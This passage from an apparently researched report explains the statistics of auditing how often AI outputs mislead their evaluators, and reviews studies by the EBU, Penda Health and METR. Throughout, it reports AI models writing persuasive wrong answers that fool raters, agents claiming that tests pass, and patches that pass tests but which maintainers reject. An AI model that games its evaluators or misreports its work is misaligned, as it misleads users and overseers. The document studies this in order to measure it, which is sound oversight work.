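At 95% confidence (z = 1.96), measuring a rate of 2% to within half a percentage point takes 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005², or about 3,000 outputs. Halving the margin to a quarter of a point quadruples the number to about 12,000, and detecting a small difference between two models can take even more. OpenAI's grader flagged fabricated facts in 0.32% of GPT-5.4's turns. Experts would have to grade about 12,300 turns to measure a rate that low to within a tenth of a point, and a sample of 3,000 would contain only about ten such turns.

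Estimating the false approval rate takes more outputs than estimating the misled rate, because only wrong outputs count towards it. If 10% of outputs are wrong, a sample of 3,000 contains 300 wrong ones, and a false approval rate of 40% would have a margin of 5.5 points either way. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take about 2,300 wrong outputs, or about 23,000 outputs in all. These figures assume that the outputs are independent. Ten turns from one confused conversation provide less information than ten turns from ten conversations, so the auditor should either take one turn from each conversation or widen the margin.

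If the experts find no cases, the formula for the interval gives a width of zero, which is wrong. It is better to use the chance of seeing no cases in n outputs, which is (1 − p)^n when the true rate is p. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 outputs with no cases, the upper bound is about 0.1%. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, apply the same arithmetic to 100,000 conversations, where a true rate of about 0.003% gives a 95% chance of at least one case.

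People may not recognise a new kind of failure from a single case. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would reliably detect an unfamiliar type of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten such types. Under those assumptions, they needed about 700,000 conversations to rule out new types occurring at the same rate of roughly 0.003%.

### Spending less expert time

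Most outputs in a random sample are unremarkable, so experts spend most of their time confirming this. An auditor can instead oversample outputs that are more likely to be wrong, or that would do more harm if they were, and then correct for this by weighting each graded output by one divided by its chance of selection. An output with a 1-in-20 chance counts as 20. Statisticians have used this method since the 1940s and 1950s. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) applies it to content that breaks a platform's rules, which is also rare within a very large volume. Williams and colleagues propose something similar for rare failures of AI models.

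In two-phase sampling, an automated grader first labels every output cheaply, and experts then grade a sample of the outputs given each label. Suppose an auditor has a random pool of 100,000 outputs and can afford 1,000 expert grades. The automated grader flags 5,000 outputs as probably misleading. Unknown to the auditor, 2,400 of these misled the evaluator, and so did 600 of the 95,000 outputs that the grader passed, so the true misled rate is 3%.

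Say the experts grade 250 flagged and 750 unflagged outputs. They should find about 120 cases in the flagged group and 5 in the other, and the auditor weights each group by its share of the pool:

0.05 × 120/250 + 0.95 × 5/750 ≈ 3.0%

The experts would spend three-quarters of their time on outputs that the grader passed. This unflagged group is 19 times larger than the flagged one, so a small error in its rate affects the total much more.

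Prediction-powered inference uses the grader's labels differently. The experts grade a simple random sample, and the auditor uses it to measure how far the automated grader is off:

corrected rate = grader's rate in the pool − (grader's rate in the sample − experts' rate in the sample)

In a typical random sample of 1,000 outputs from this pool, the grader would flag 50, 24 of them correctly, and miss 6 cases. The experts would count 30, so the grader's rate would be 2 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from its 5% rate in the pool gives 3%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the interval remains valid however bad the grader is, and they trace the estimator back to the "difference estimator" in survey sampling.

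A valid interval can still be wide, and its width now depends mainly on how often the grader is wrong. In this example the grader makes 32 mistakes per thousand outputs and there are only 30 real cases, so the correction adds slightly more noise than it removes. This is a general problem with rare failures. A grader can be right about 97% of outputs, as this one is, and still not help. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the grader's labels a weight between 0 (ignore them) and 1 (the full correction). The best weight in this example is about 0.47.

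| How the auditor uses 1,000 expert grades | 95% margin around 3% |
|---|---|
| Random sample, automated grader ignored | ±1.06 points |
| Random sample, full correction | ±1.11 points |
| Random sample, grader's labels weighted at 0.47 | ±0.84 points |
| Two-phase sample, 250 flagged and 750 unflagged | ±0.62 points |

A simple random sample would need about 2,900 expert grades to match the last row. Choosing outputs well and using the grader's labels in the estimate separately reduce the number of expert grades needed, and an auditor can do both. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) focuses on the distinction between the two. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) apply the correction within groups of outputs. They expect the largest gains where the grader's accuracy varies between groups, as it might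 if the grader were reliable on arithmetic and poor on medical advice.

Reweighted estimates become fragile when they depend on a few heavily weighted outputs. In the two-phase example, each case found among the unflagged outputs stands for about 127 outputs in the pool, so finding eight cases instead of five would raise the estimate by about 0.4 points. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a more extreme version of this problem in tests on generated code. When the oversampling covered the failures poorly, standard reweighted estimates fell far below the direct count, or far above it if a single rare failure accounted for the whole estimate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) limits the problem by mixing ordinary random draws into the oversampling, which caps the weights.

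The auditor also has to know each output's chance of selection. OpenAI's LASER tool combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the data most worth evaluating. A tool like this could help an auditor form the groups. But if the developer handed over only the conversations the tool picked, no weighting could recover the overall rate.

Having experts grade a fresh subset of the audited traffic allows the automated grader's errors to be measured on the model being audited. It also protects against a developer that supplies a flattering validation set. The alternative is to measure the grader's errors once and reuse the correction, as *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) does for online content. It sorts items into buckets by a model's score, labels a sample from each bucket, and then estimates prevalence in later experiments from the bucket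 sizes alone. This is risky for AI models because a new model may word its errors more convincingly. The grader would then pass more of them, and the old correction would be too small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a grader's error rates can differ between models. It also warns that small calibration sets make corrected estimates unstable, which a fresh subset does not fix if it is small.

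### When the experts are wrong

So far the reference grade has counted as the truth. In practice experts miss some errors and object to some correct answers, and when the thing being measured is rare, the mistaken objections dominate. Say 1% of outputs truly belong in the count, and experts recognise 90% of these but also wrongly include 2% of the rest. They would report:

0.90 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% ≈ 2.9%

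The reported rate is nearly three times the true one, and about 69% of the reported cases are mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) analyse this bias for automated judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, but the same algebra applies to human judges. With these error rates, experts overstate any true rate below about 17% and understate any rate above it.

An auditor who knows the experts' error rates can correct their results with the same formula used for a monitor's flag rate. To learn those rates, the auditor can slip in outputs whose correct grade is certain, such as programs with exhaustive tests. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend includes the uncertainty from this check, which is large for rare events. With 3,000 graded outputs, 500 known negatives and 100 known positives, a corrected rate of 1% would have a margin of roughly 1.5 points, so the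 audit could not rule out a true rate of zero. With 5,000 known negatives, the margin shrinks to about 0.8 points. The number of known positives matters far less here, because nearly all the experts' mistakes come from the 99% of outputs that are negative.

A second opinion usually takes less work than a correction. If another expert with the same error rates independently checks every reported case and only confirmed cases count, the reported rate falls to about 0.85%, with roughly 3% more grading. Having three experts grade every output and taking the majority verdict would give a reported rate of about 1.1%, but would triple the grading. Both calculations assume that the experts err independently, but two doctors who learned the same outdated guideline will make the same mistake. An expert who sees only suspected cases will also expect to find errors, so the auditor should mix in outputs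 that the first expert passed.

Expert error also raises or lowers the measured false approval rate, depending on whether experts and evaluators make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and evaluators approve 40 of the wrong ones and 90% of the correct ones. Experts who catch 90% of the wrong outputs and mistakenly reject 2% of the correct ones would label 90 wrong outputs and 18 correct ones as wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated to the evaluators', evaluators will have approved about 52 of these 108 outputs. The audit would then report a false approval rate of 48% instead of 40%, and a misled rate of 5.2% instead of 4%. Now suppose the experts never reject a correct answer, but the 10 errors they miss are all among the 40 that fooled the evaluators. The audit would find 30 approvals among 90 errors and report a false approval rate of 33%. The second pattern is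 more worrying because the audit misses the answers that are persuasive enough to fool the experts too.

### Separating persuasive wording from hard errors

Excess false approval is the part of false approval that presentation causes. To measure it, the auditor can take wrong outputs from the sample and have someone rewrite each one plainly, keeping the error but removing the confident tone, padding and polished formatting. The auditor then randomly assigns evaluators to see either the original outputs or the plain versions, and no evaluator sees the same question twice. If evaluators approve 60% of the originals and 45% of the plain versions, the excess is 15 percentage points.

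With 200 errors and one evaluator per version, the margin of error on those 15 points would be about 10 points either way. Cutting that to 5 points would take about 750 errors. At an error rate of 10%, the auditor would have to re-grade about 7,500 outputs to find that many. Having several evaluators judge each version also narrows the margin, though it can't make a small set of errors representative.

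The difficult part is separating the error from its presentation. If a model invents a statistic to support a false claim, removing the statistic makes the answer plainer but also removes one of its errors. The auditor could write two plain versions, one with the statistic and one without, and report the difference for each. An expert who knows the error may also give it away when rewriting the answer. A second expert who doesn't know the purpose should therefore check that the error is intact and no easier to find.

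Correct answers need plain versions too, because evaluators may distrust terse answers whether they are right or wrong. If approval of correct answers falls by the same 15 points, the model's style makes people more trusting in general. If it barely falls, the style conceals errors in particular, which is a more serious finding.

Wen and colleagues' reading task came close to this control, since it compared two arguments for the same wrong option. Between 71% and 76% of the evaluators in that task made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs, so the effect was not due to a few gullible people. But the baseline arguments came from the model before RLHF and were often inconsistent. The comparison therefore measured what RLHF added, whereas comparing against a plain version measures the total effect of presentation, including any persuasive habits the model had before RLHF.

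### Outputs with no agreed right answer

Re-grading works best when experts would agree on the verdict, but much of what people ask AI models for, such as marriage advice, a summary of a long report or a draft business plan, can vary in quality without having a single right answer. Excluding these outputs would simplify the audit, but it would also remove some of the conversations where the risk appears highest, such as those about relationships in Anthropic's study of Claude.

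Experts can still check parts of these answers, such as a summary's claims about a document or any statement about divorce law in marriage advice. For the rest, the auditor can ask several experts a narrower question, such as whether a competent professional would find the advice acceptable. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on the correct verdict or that a rule fixed in advance settles their disagreements, and leave modeling the disagreement itself to future work. A majority vote is such a rule, but it hides how close the vote was, so it would be more honest to report the split cases separately. If 2% of the sampled outputs were approved by evaluators but rejected by all the experts, and another 6% were approved but divided the experts, the misled rate is between 2% and 8%. More grading won't narrow that range, because it reflects real disagreement about what a good answer is.

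### Long tasks that a transcript can't settle

When a coding agent reports that it has fixed a bug and that all tests pass, an expert who reads only the transcript has to trust the tool outputs and can't check whether the bug is gone. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change things outside the conversation. An auditor who has no logs can't use public chat data as a substitute. When Sheahan and Carroll used old public conversations to predict how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in ChatGPT, their prediction errors were about 37 times larger in the categories most closely tied to agent work than in the others.

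For code, an expert can sometimes reconstruct the situation in which the agent worked. In an experiment on about 120,000 agent runs by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues restored the codebase as it had been at the time, including files not yet committed to the project's history, and ran commands in it. An auditor could use the same approach to rerun the tests that an agent claimed had passed. The researchers used another AI model to imitate the services they could not restore. When that model had all its aids, an automated judge could not tell simulated runs from real ones. Such imitation is useful for predicting how a model would behave, but it doesn't help with a reference grade, because a plausible reply from a simulated server is not evidence of what the real server returned.

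The employee runs also came from the subset for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, and such runs may differ from the rest. If experts can check only 70% of an audit's agent tasks and find a misled rate of 3% among them, the rate for all tasks could be from 2.1% to 32.1%. Better records would narrow this range more than additional experts would. The developer could select tasks at random as they begin and, with the user's consent, save the files, test results and sent messages when each ends. Some outcomes would still take weeks to appear, such as a data error that surfaces in the next quarterly accounts. For those tasks, the auditor would have to ask the user later.

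## What past expert re-grading has shown

Experts have graded thousands of AI outputs in journalism and hundreds in programming. In medicine, physicians have mostly graded care that clinicians gave with or without an AI tool. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists grade AI assistants' answers about the news and published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports physicians' ratings of patient visits at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi where some clinicians used a tool built on an OpenAI model. It also describes a smaller audit of the tool's own answers. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, organised two reviews of AI-written code, a small one in *Research Update* (2025) and a larger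 one in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

Expert re-grading can show how often a product misleads people only if it uses answers the product gave to real users and a record of whether those users approved them.

| Exercise | What the experts graded | Outputs from real use? | First verdict recorded? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, 2025 | 2,709 answers to 30 news questions, graded by 271 journalists | No, requested for the study | No | Errors |
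| Korom and colleagues, main study | 5,666 patient visits, graded by 108 physicians | Yes, but the physicians graded the clinician's care, not the AI's output | Partly, since logs show whether clinicians resolved a warning | The tool's effect on clinicians' errors |
| Korom and colleagues, earlier audit | 100 cases with an AI response, graded by Penda's quality team | Yes | Partly, from the clinician's notes before and after the response | Errors, and some of the clinicians' reactions |
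| METR, 2025 | 15 code changes, graded by METR staff | No, requested for the study | Yes, by automated tests | Faults that tests overlook |
| METR, 2026 | 296 code changes, graded by four software maintainers | No, written for a benchmark | Yes, by automated tests | How often tests approve code that experts reject |

### Journalists grading answers about the news

The 30 questions came from real audience searches, such as how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked them in 14 languages, using the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each prompt told the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which few ordinary users would do. The organisers hid the assistants' names, and journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether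 it attributed opinions to their organisation.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by inaccuracies, including misquotation (20%), and missing context (14%). An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

The ranking of the assistants depends on which of these faults are counted. Gemini did worst overall, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the others. Nearly all of that gap came from sourcing. Gemini did best on factual accuracy alone, according to the counts in the EBU appendix, with significant inaccuracies in 13.9% of its answers, compared with 16.3% for Perplexity, 18.4% for Copilot and 19.9% for ChatGPT. These differences are small for a study with only 30 questions, but they do not support calling Gemini the least accurate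 of the four.

The rate of significant factual inaccuracy across all four assistants was 17%, which is the study's closest equivalent to an error rate in the sense used here. Nobody recorded whether a reader would have believed the answers, so the misled rate on these questions could be anything from zero to 17%, assuming the journalists graded correctly. In a separate survey, the BBC found that just over a third of UK adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. Multiplying the two figures would not give a reliable misled rate, because people who trust AI in general may still doubt a particular answer, and sceptics may believe one that looks well sourced.

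Sourcing faults also matter here because a citation gives the reader a reason to approve an answer without checking it. When Radio France asked about a gesture by Elon Musk, Gemini presented a satirical radio sketch as fact, altered a quotation from it and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information. A reader who trusted Radio France and did not open the link could easily have accepted the answer.

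The journalists knew that an AI system had written everything they graded. They also worked for broadcasters that want more control over how AI companies use their content, which could have made them harsher. Project teams checked whether the evidence supported each significant issue, but the published method describes no matching search for errors in the answers that passed, so the checks tended to make the results more lenient. The method also doesn't describe a second, independent grading of the same answers, so there is no way to tell how much the result depended on who graded them.

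The rate of significant issues depended on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, significant issues appeared in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories. The organisers had to choose their questions well in advance, so they probably included fewer of these stories than people ask about in practice.

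Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) describes a Polish replication with similar results, which suggests that the problem was not limited to one set of graders. In the BBC's part of the research, however, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) reported that the EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. But in July 2026 the EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures, according to the same trade site's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

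Two newer tests used deliberately difficult questions. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They did better than ordinary search engines, while the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse. This comparison is useful because an error rate alone does not show whether people would be better off without the product. Since February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact has asked chatbots about claims it was investigating, and it logged 39 major errors in the first five months. Its reporters chose claims that were already causing confusion, so even a complete error rate from that test would not describe everyday use.

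### Physicians grading visits at Penda Health

Penda's tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. It showed a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell for an optional warning, and a red pop-up for a warning the clinician had to acknowledge. From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. Physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of visits on a five-point scale, where 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. They didn't know that the study concerned a tool, or which clinicians had it.

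In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published effect sizes imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to about 49%. That is good evidence that the tool helped, but the 49% is not the AI's error rate, because it includes both errors that AI Consult missed and errors made when clinicians ignored its warnings.

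Another result in the paper is closer to a measure of misleading outputs. The physicians found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the tool's last response on treatment was green, and a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where its last response on diagnosis was green. A green tick beside a real error is a wrong output, and a clinician who sees it and carries on has in effect approved it. However, these figures include visits in which the tool ran silently and the clinician saw no tick. Korom and colleagues have the data to restrict the calculation to clinicians who saw the response, which would give something close to a misled rate. They also collected clinicians' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual responses, which an auditor could compare with the physicians' grades.

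The reliability of such a rate would depend on the physicians, who often disagreed. Two of them independently rated 1,387 of the visits, and their scores were within one point of each other in 66% to 78% of cases, depending on the category. On whether a visit contained a treatment error, their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With errors in about half of all visits, that implies they disagreed nearly 40% of the time. Counting only the errors that both physicians saw would have lowered the treatment error rate from a little over half to about a third. Some of the errors behind the green ticks may therefore be differences of opinion about good care.

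Penda's earlier audit was much smaller but was a direct review of the AI's answers. In 2024 the company's quality team reviewed 100 random cases from the first version of the tool. For each case, it had the clinician's notes from before the AI response, the response itself and the final notes. The team gave 64 responses the top score of 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a neutral 3, and could not assess the remaining case. It judged none of the responses harmful, but with only 99 assessed, the true rate of harmful responses could still be as high as 3%.

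The design has most of what an audit of misleading outputs needs: a random sample, real use, an expert grade for each output and evidence of what the clinician did next. It lacks independence, because Penda's staff were grading a tool that Penda was developing and could see the clinician's reaction while they graded. They often found that clinicians had ignored correct and useful advice. A misled rate doesn't count these mistakes, although ignoring good advice can harm a patient as much as believing a wrong answer.

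### Maintainers grading code that had passed its tests

In programming, automated tests often give the first verdict, and METR's two reviews checked what the tests had let through.

The 2025 review used 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of them (±19 percentage points). METR staff read 15 of its patches (proposed code changes) and concluded that none was ready to merge. Many of the patches worked as intended but had poor formatting, too few tests of their own or untidy code. METR cautioned against taking the absolute numbers too seriously because there were so few tasks.

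For the 2026 review, METR recruited maintainers, the people who look after a software project and decide what goes into it. They read patches that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI model had written each patch. It did tell them that the patches had passed automated tests, because the usual testing tools did not work on old versions of the code. Their judgments were therefore not independent of the test results and may have been more lenient.

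On average, the share of patches that passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share that the maintainers would have merged. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as a rejection, so this gap is also the share of all patches that passed the tests but were rejected by the maintainers. If every rejection meant the code was wrong, the misled rate would be about 35%, with the tests as the evaluator. The true figure is lower because the maintainers also rejected working code for bad style or for ignoring a project's conventions.

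Some rejections were also arbitrary. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the acceptance rate for AI patches by 0.68, which reduced the gap to 24.2 points. Together, the original and adjusted gaps imply that about 58 of every 100 AI patches passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23. About 35 of the 77 rejected patches would therefore have passed the tests, a false approval rate of about 45%, counting rejections over style.

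The adjustment is rough because the 68% comes from only 47 human patches and has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR left out of its published uncertainty. With that margin included, the adjusted gap could be anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. The gap is large even at the lower end, and it stayed large when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

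METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. Maintainers accepted such patches for only one of the 27 problems METR checked, but those problems were not a random sample. In *Separating signal from noise*, OpenAI warns that tests written to check one particular change can be too strict about other solutions. If the tests were too strict, the gap between the two acceptance rates would shrink. But maintainers would still have rejected the same number of patches that passed the tests, so the evidence that bad code can pass the tests does not depend on METR's assumption.

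The size of the difference matters because companies and forecasters use test results to judge what models can do. The task length at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of success was about 50 minutes of human work according to the tests, but about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. The models had one attempt and no feedback, so METR does not claim that they were incapable of writing acceptable code.

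The evidence is weaker on whether newer models more often produce patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share of patches that passed the tests rose sharply, but so did the share that passed even though the maintainer judged that they didn't solve the problem. Across the five models, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers. The difference was not significant at the 5% level, and it shrank when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

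### Whether enough experts exist, and whether they agree

Recruiting experts is feasible in some fields. The physicians in the Penda study trained by video call, had regular sessions for questions, and produced about 7,000 ratings, or roughly 65 each. The EBU's journalists graded about 11 answers each because so many newsrooms took part. Both exercises were about as large as the 3,000 outputs needed to measure a misled rate of 2% to within half a point, but far smaller than the 23,000 needed to measure the false approval rate precisely when one output in ten is wrong.

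Narrow specialists are harder to find. METR cold-emailed maintainers and paid them by the hour, with a bonus for reviews their peers rated highly. It recruited four people, who covered three of the benchmark's twelve projects. An audit of a coding agent would need reviewers for thousands of private codebases, and most people who know a private codebase well work for the company that owns it.

Expert grading also takes time. The EBU collected its answers by June 2025 and published in October, by which point the free version of ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Automated graders could speed this up. Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and o3 rate the Penda visits, and the models' ratings agreed with the physicians' slightly more than the physicians' ratings agreed with each other. But the tool reduced treatment errors by 21.5% and 19.1% according to the models' ratings, compared with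 12.7% according to the physicians'. The models may have rated more consistently, which would make a real effect easier to see. Or they may have favored the same treatments as the model behind the tool, since all three came from OpenAI.

Disagreement among experts is a bigger obstacle than recruiting them. The physicians disagreed about treatment errors in nearly 40% of visits, and the maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their projects had previously accepted. This matters less when a study compares two groups that the same experts grade blind, as at Penda, because careless or harsh grading affects both groups. An audit that reports a single low rate has no comparison group, so it would need narrower questions than whether a treatment plan is good, such as whether the dose is within the recommended range.

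### What the developer's involvement changed

OpenAI paid for the Penda study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis and reporting. There is little sign that this kept bad news out of the paper, which reports that the physicians' agreement was low and that patients did not differ significantly in how they felt afterwards. Of the patients whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% reported not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others. The choice of question may matter more. The study tested whether clinicians did better with the tool, which is a reasonable question for a clinic and also suits a company that sells the underlying model. The main analysis did not include a count of wrong answers that clinicians accepted, which would have been less flattering.

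The developers had no such role in the EBU and METR exercises, which reported unfavourable results for named products. However, the organisers had no access to real conversations. The EBU wrote prompts and collected the replies itself, and METR used patches that the research group Epoch AI had already generated.

Penda's case suggests that auditors could get real outputs without going through the developer. As the customer, Penda could see the model's input, its output and what the clinician finally wrote for more than 8,000 model calls a day. Other businesses that build on these models may keep similar records, which auditors could ask to see. Their traffic would not represent ordinary ChatGPT use, but auditing it would cover outputs missing from OpenAI's published counts for GPT-5.4, which left out API traffic.

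## What rater agreement and other grading statistics reveal

Expert re-grading takes months, but developers can collect other statistics about their raters more easily as the work goes on. The most familiar is how often two raters agree. Agreement is easy to calculate because it needs no reference grade, but without one it can't show how often raters approve wrong answers. Other statistics, such as the share of deliberately planted errors that raters catch, come closer to measuring this, although a developer could make any of these statistics look better than it should.

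### Agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose two raters judge 1,000 outputs. They both approve 800, both reject 80 and disagree on 120, with each rater approving 60 of those. Their agreement is 88%. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because each rater approves 86% of outputs, and two raters who approved 86% at random would agree on 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76%.

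Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, kappa is (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or 0.50, where 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree, if nearly all their verdicts are the same. In a test of *ragR* (2026), a software package for assessing systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, two annotators disagreed on only 1 of 30 statements. But one of them had marked every statement as supported, so the agreement expected by chance was also 29 out of 30, and kappa was zero. The same problem will arise in audits of production outputs if raters approve nearly everything. A developer could then quote either raw agreement or kappa, whichever looked better. Publishing the four underlying counts (both approve, both reject,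 only the first approves, only the second approves) lets readers calculate both.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Neither percent agreement nor kappa uses the right answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. If two raters both approve all 900 correct outputs and the same 60 wrong ones, they agree on every output and kappa is 1, but their false approval rate is 60%.

Training can push a model in this direction. Suppose that before training, each rater approved 40 of the 100 wrong outputs, and their mistakes were unrelated. They would both have approved 16, both rejected 36 and disagreed on the other 48. After training, the model's errors fool both raters in the same way.

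| | Unrelated mistakes | Same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| False approval rate | 40% | 60% |
| Agreement | 95.2% | 100% |
| Kappa | 0.57 | 1.00 |

A developer that tracked only agreement would conclude that its raters had improved.

Raters may make the same mistakes because they follow the same instructions, work under the same time pressure and respond to the same cues. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data, and suggests fact-checking and expert labels as remedies. Adding more raters of the same kind would not help much, since a majority of three would approve the same 60 errors.

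If a question has a right answer and two raters give opposite verdicts, one of them must be wrong. Two raters who disagree on 25% of outputs therefore have an average error rate of at least 12.5%. High agreement, however, sets no useful upper limit on their error rate.

### How often raters and experts agree

Published agreement rates have stayed near 70% for years. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI trained with about 40 contractors. The contractors who produced the training data agreed on 72.6% of comparisons (±1.5 points). A separate group, which had not taken the screening test, agreed on 77.3% (±1.3). When raters choose between two answers in random order, chance agreement is about 50%, so 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45.

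*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals compare AI models' work with that of human experts on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Two professionals judging the same work agreed 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7% of the time. The team counted a tie against a win as half an agreement, so two graders picking at random among win, tie and loss would score 56%. The team considered kappa less suitable for a three-step scale. However, a weighted version of kappa handles such scales, and *ragR* compared its annotators on one.

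Agreement depends heavily on difficulty, which these averages don't show. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest. In GDPval, agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. A better model could therefore lower agreement even if the raters were as careful as before. The automated grader also agreed less with the professionals on capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues relate to evidence that models favour their own answers.

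Agreement with experts, reported separately for easy and hard tasks, would be a better statistic than agreement between raters, because an expert may catch an error that every rater misses. But a developer has several ways to raise it:

- It can let the judges talk first. The researchers in the summarisation project agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed.
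- It can drop the hard cases. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, tested AI judges on comparisons where all three human annotators had agreed.
- It can select raters who already agree with its own staff. The summarisation project kept raters who met a minimum standard for speed and for agreement with the researchers.

There can be good reasons for each of these. Removing careless raters, for example, might improve the data, although the summarisation team found that excluding raters with poorer agreement did not make its reward model more accurate. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A developer should therefore publish its figures both with and without the raters it excluded.

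Experts may also disagree with each other, as the physicians in the Penda study did. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing in mental health, cites earlier work in which experts often failed to settle disagreements among ordinary raters and added new ones that reflected their professional backgrounds.

### Planted errors

A developer can also insert known errors into the answers that raters see and measure the share the raters miss, which is their false approval rate on those errors. The main weakness of agreement is that it can be high even when raters all miss the same error, whereas this test counts every miss.

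OpenAI has tested how well the people who rated ChatGPT's answers could find planted bugs. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors edited subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, and other contractors from the pool used for ChatGPT's training reviewed it. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per example. ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code, both still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. The researchers attributed most of the gap to the contractors' shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for example) and the difficulty of the bugs. However, the models invented problems far more often than the contractors did.

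Raters' scores on planted errors depend on who plants the errors and how. OpenAI's contractors had to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs subtler. A developer that wanted a flattering result could plant obvious mistakes or tell raters which week the test would run.

Even an honest test may use the wrong kind of error. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their planted bugs were quite different from the errors models make naturally. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tested AI models as reviewers of hardware designs, found that artificial bugs concealed how often the reviewers missed real ones, and it recommends using real defects where possible. This matters a great deal in an audit of misleading answers, because an error that a contractor inserts into a sound answer will not reflect any way the model has learned to present its own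 errors. The auditor could instead reuse unedited wrong answers that experts found in earlier production samples, though this would still leave out errors the experts missed.

A rater who rejects every answer catches every planted error, so the developer should also mix in correct answers and report, alongside the detection rate, how many of those the raters reject.

### Second reviews

In a second review, another person judges an output that the first rater approved. The overturn rate is the share of approvals that the second reviewer reverses. If the second reviewer is always right, the misled rate equals the overturn rate times the share of outputs that the first rater approved.

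McAleese and colleagues published two figures of this kind for ChatGPT training data, most of it unrelated to code. A second contractor, working without help, gave a much lower rating to 6% of the answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". The team also had CriticGPT look for problems in a large set of "flawless" answers. When it found a problem, the team showed its criticism to contractors, who agreed in 24% of these cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating.

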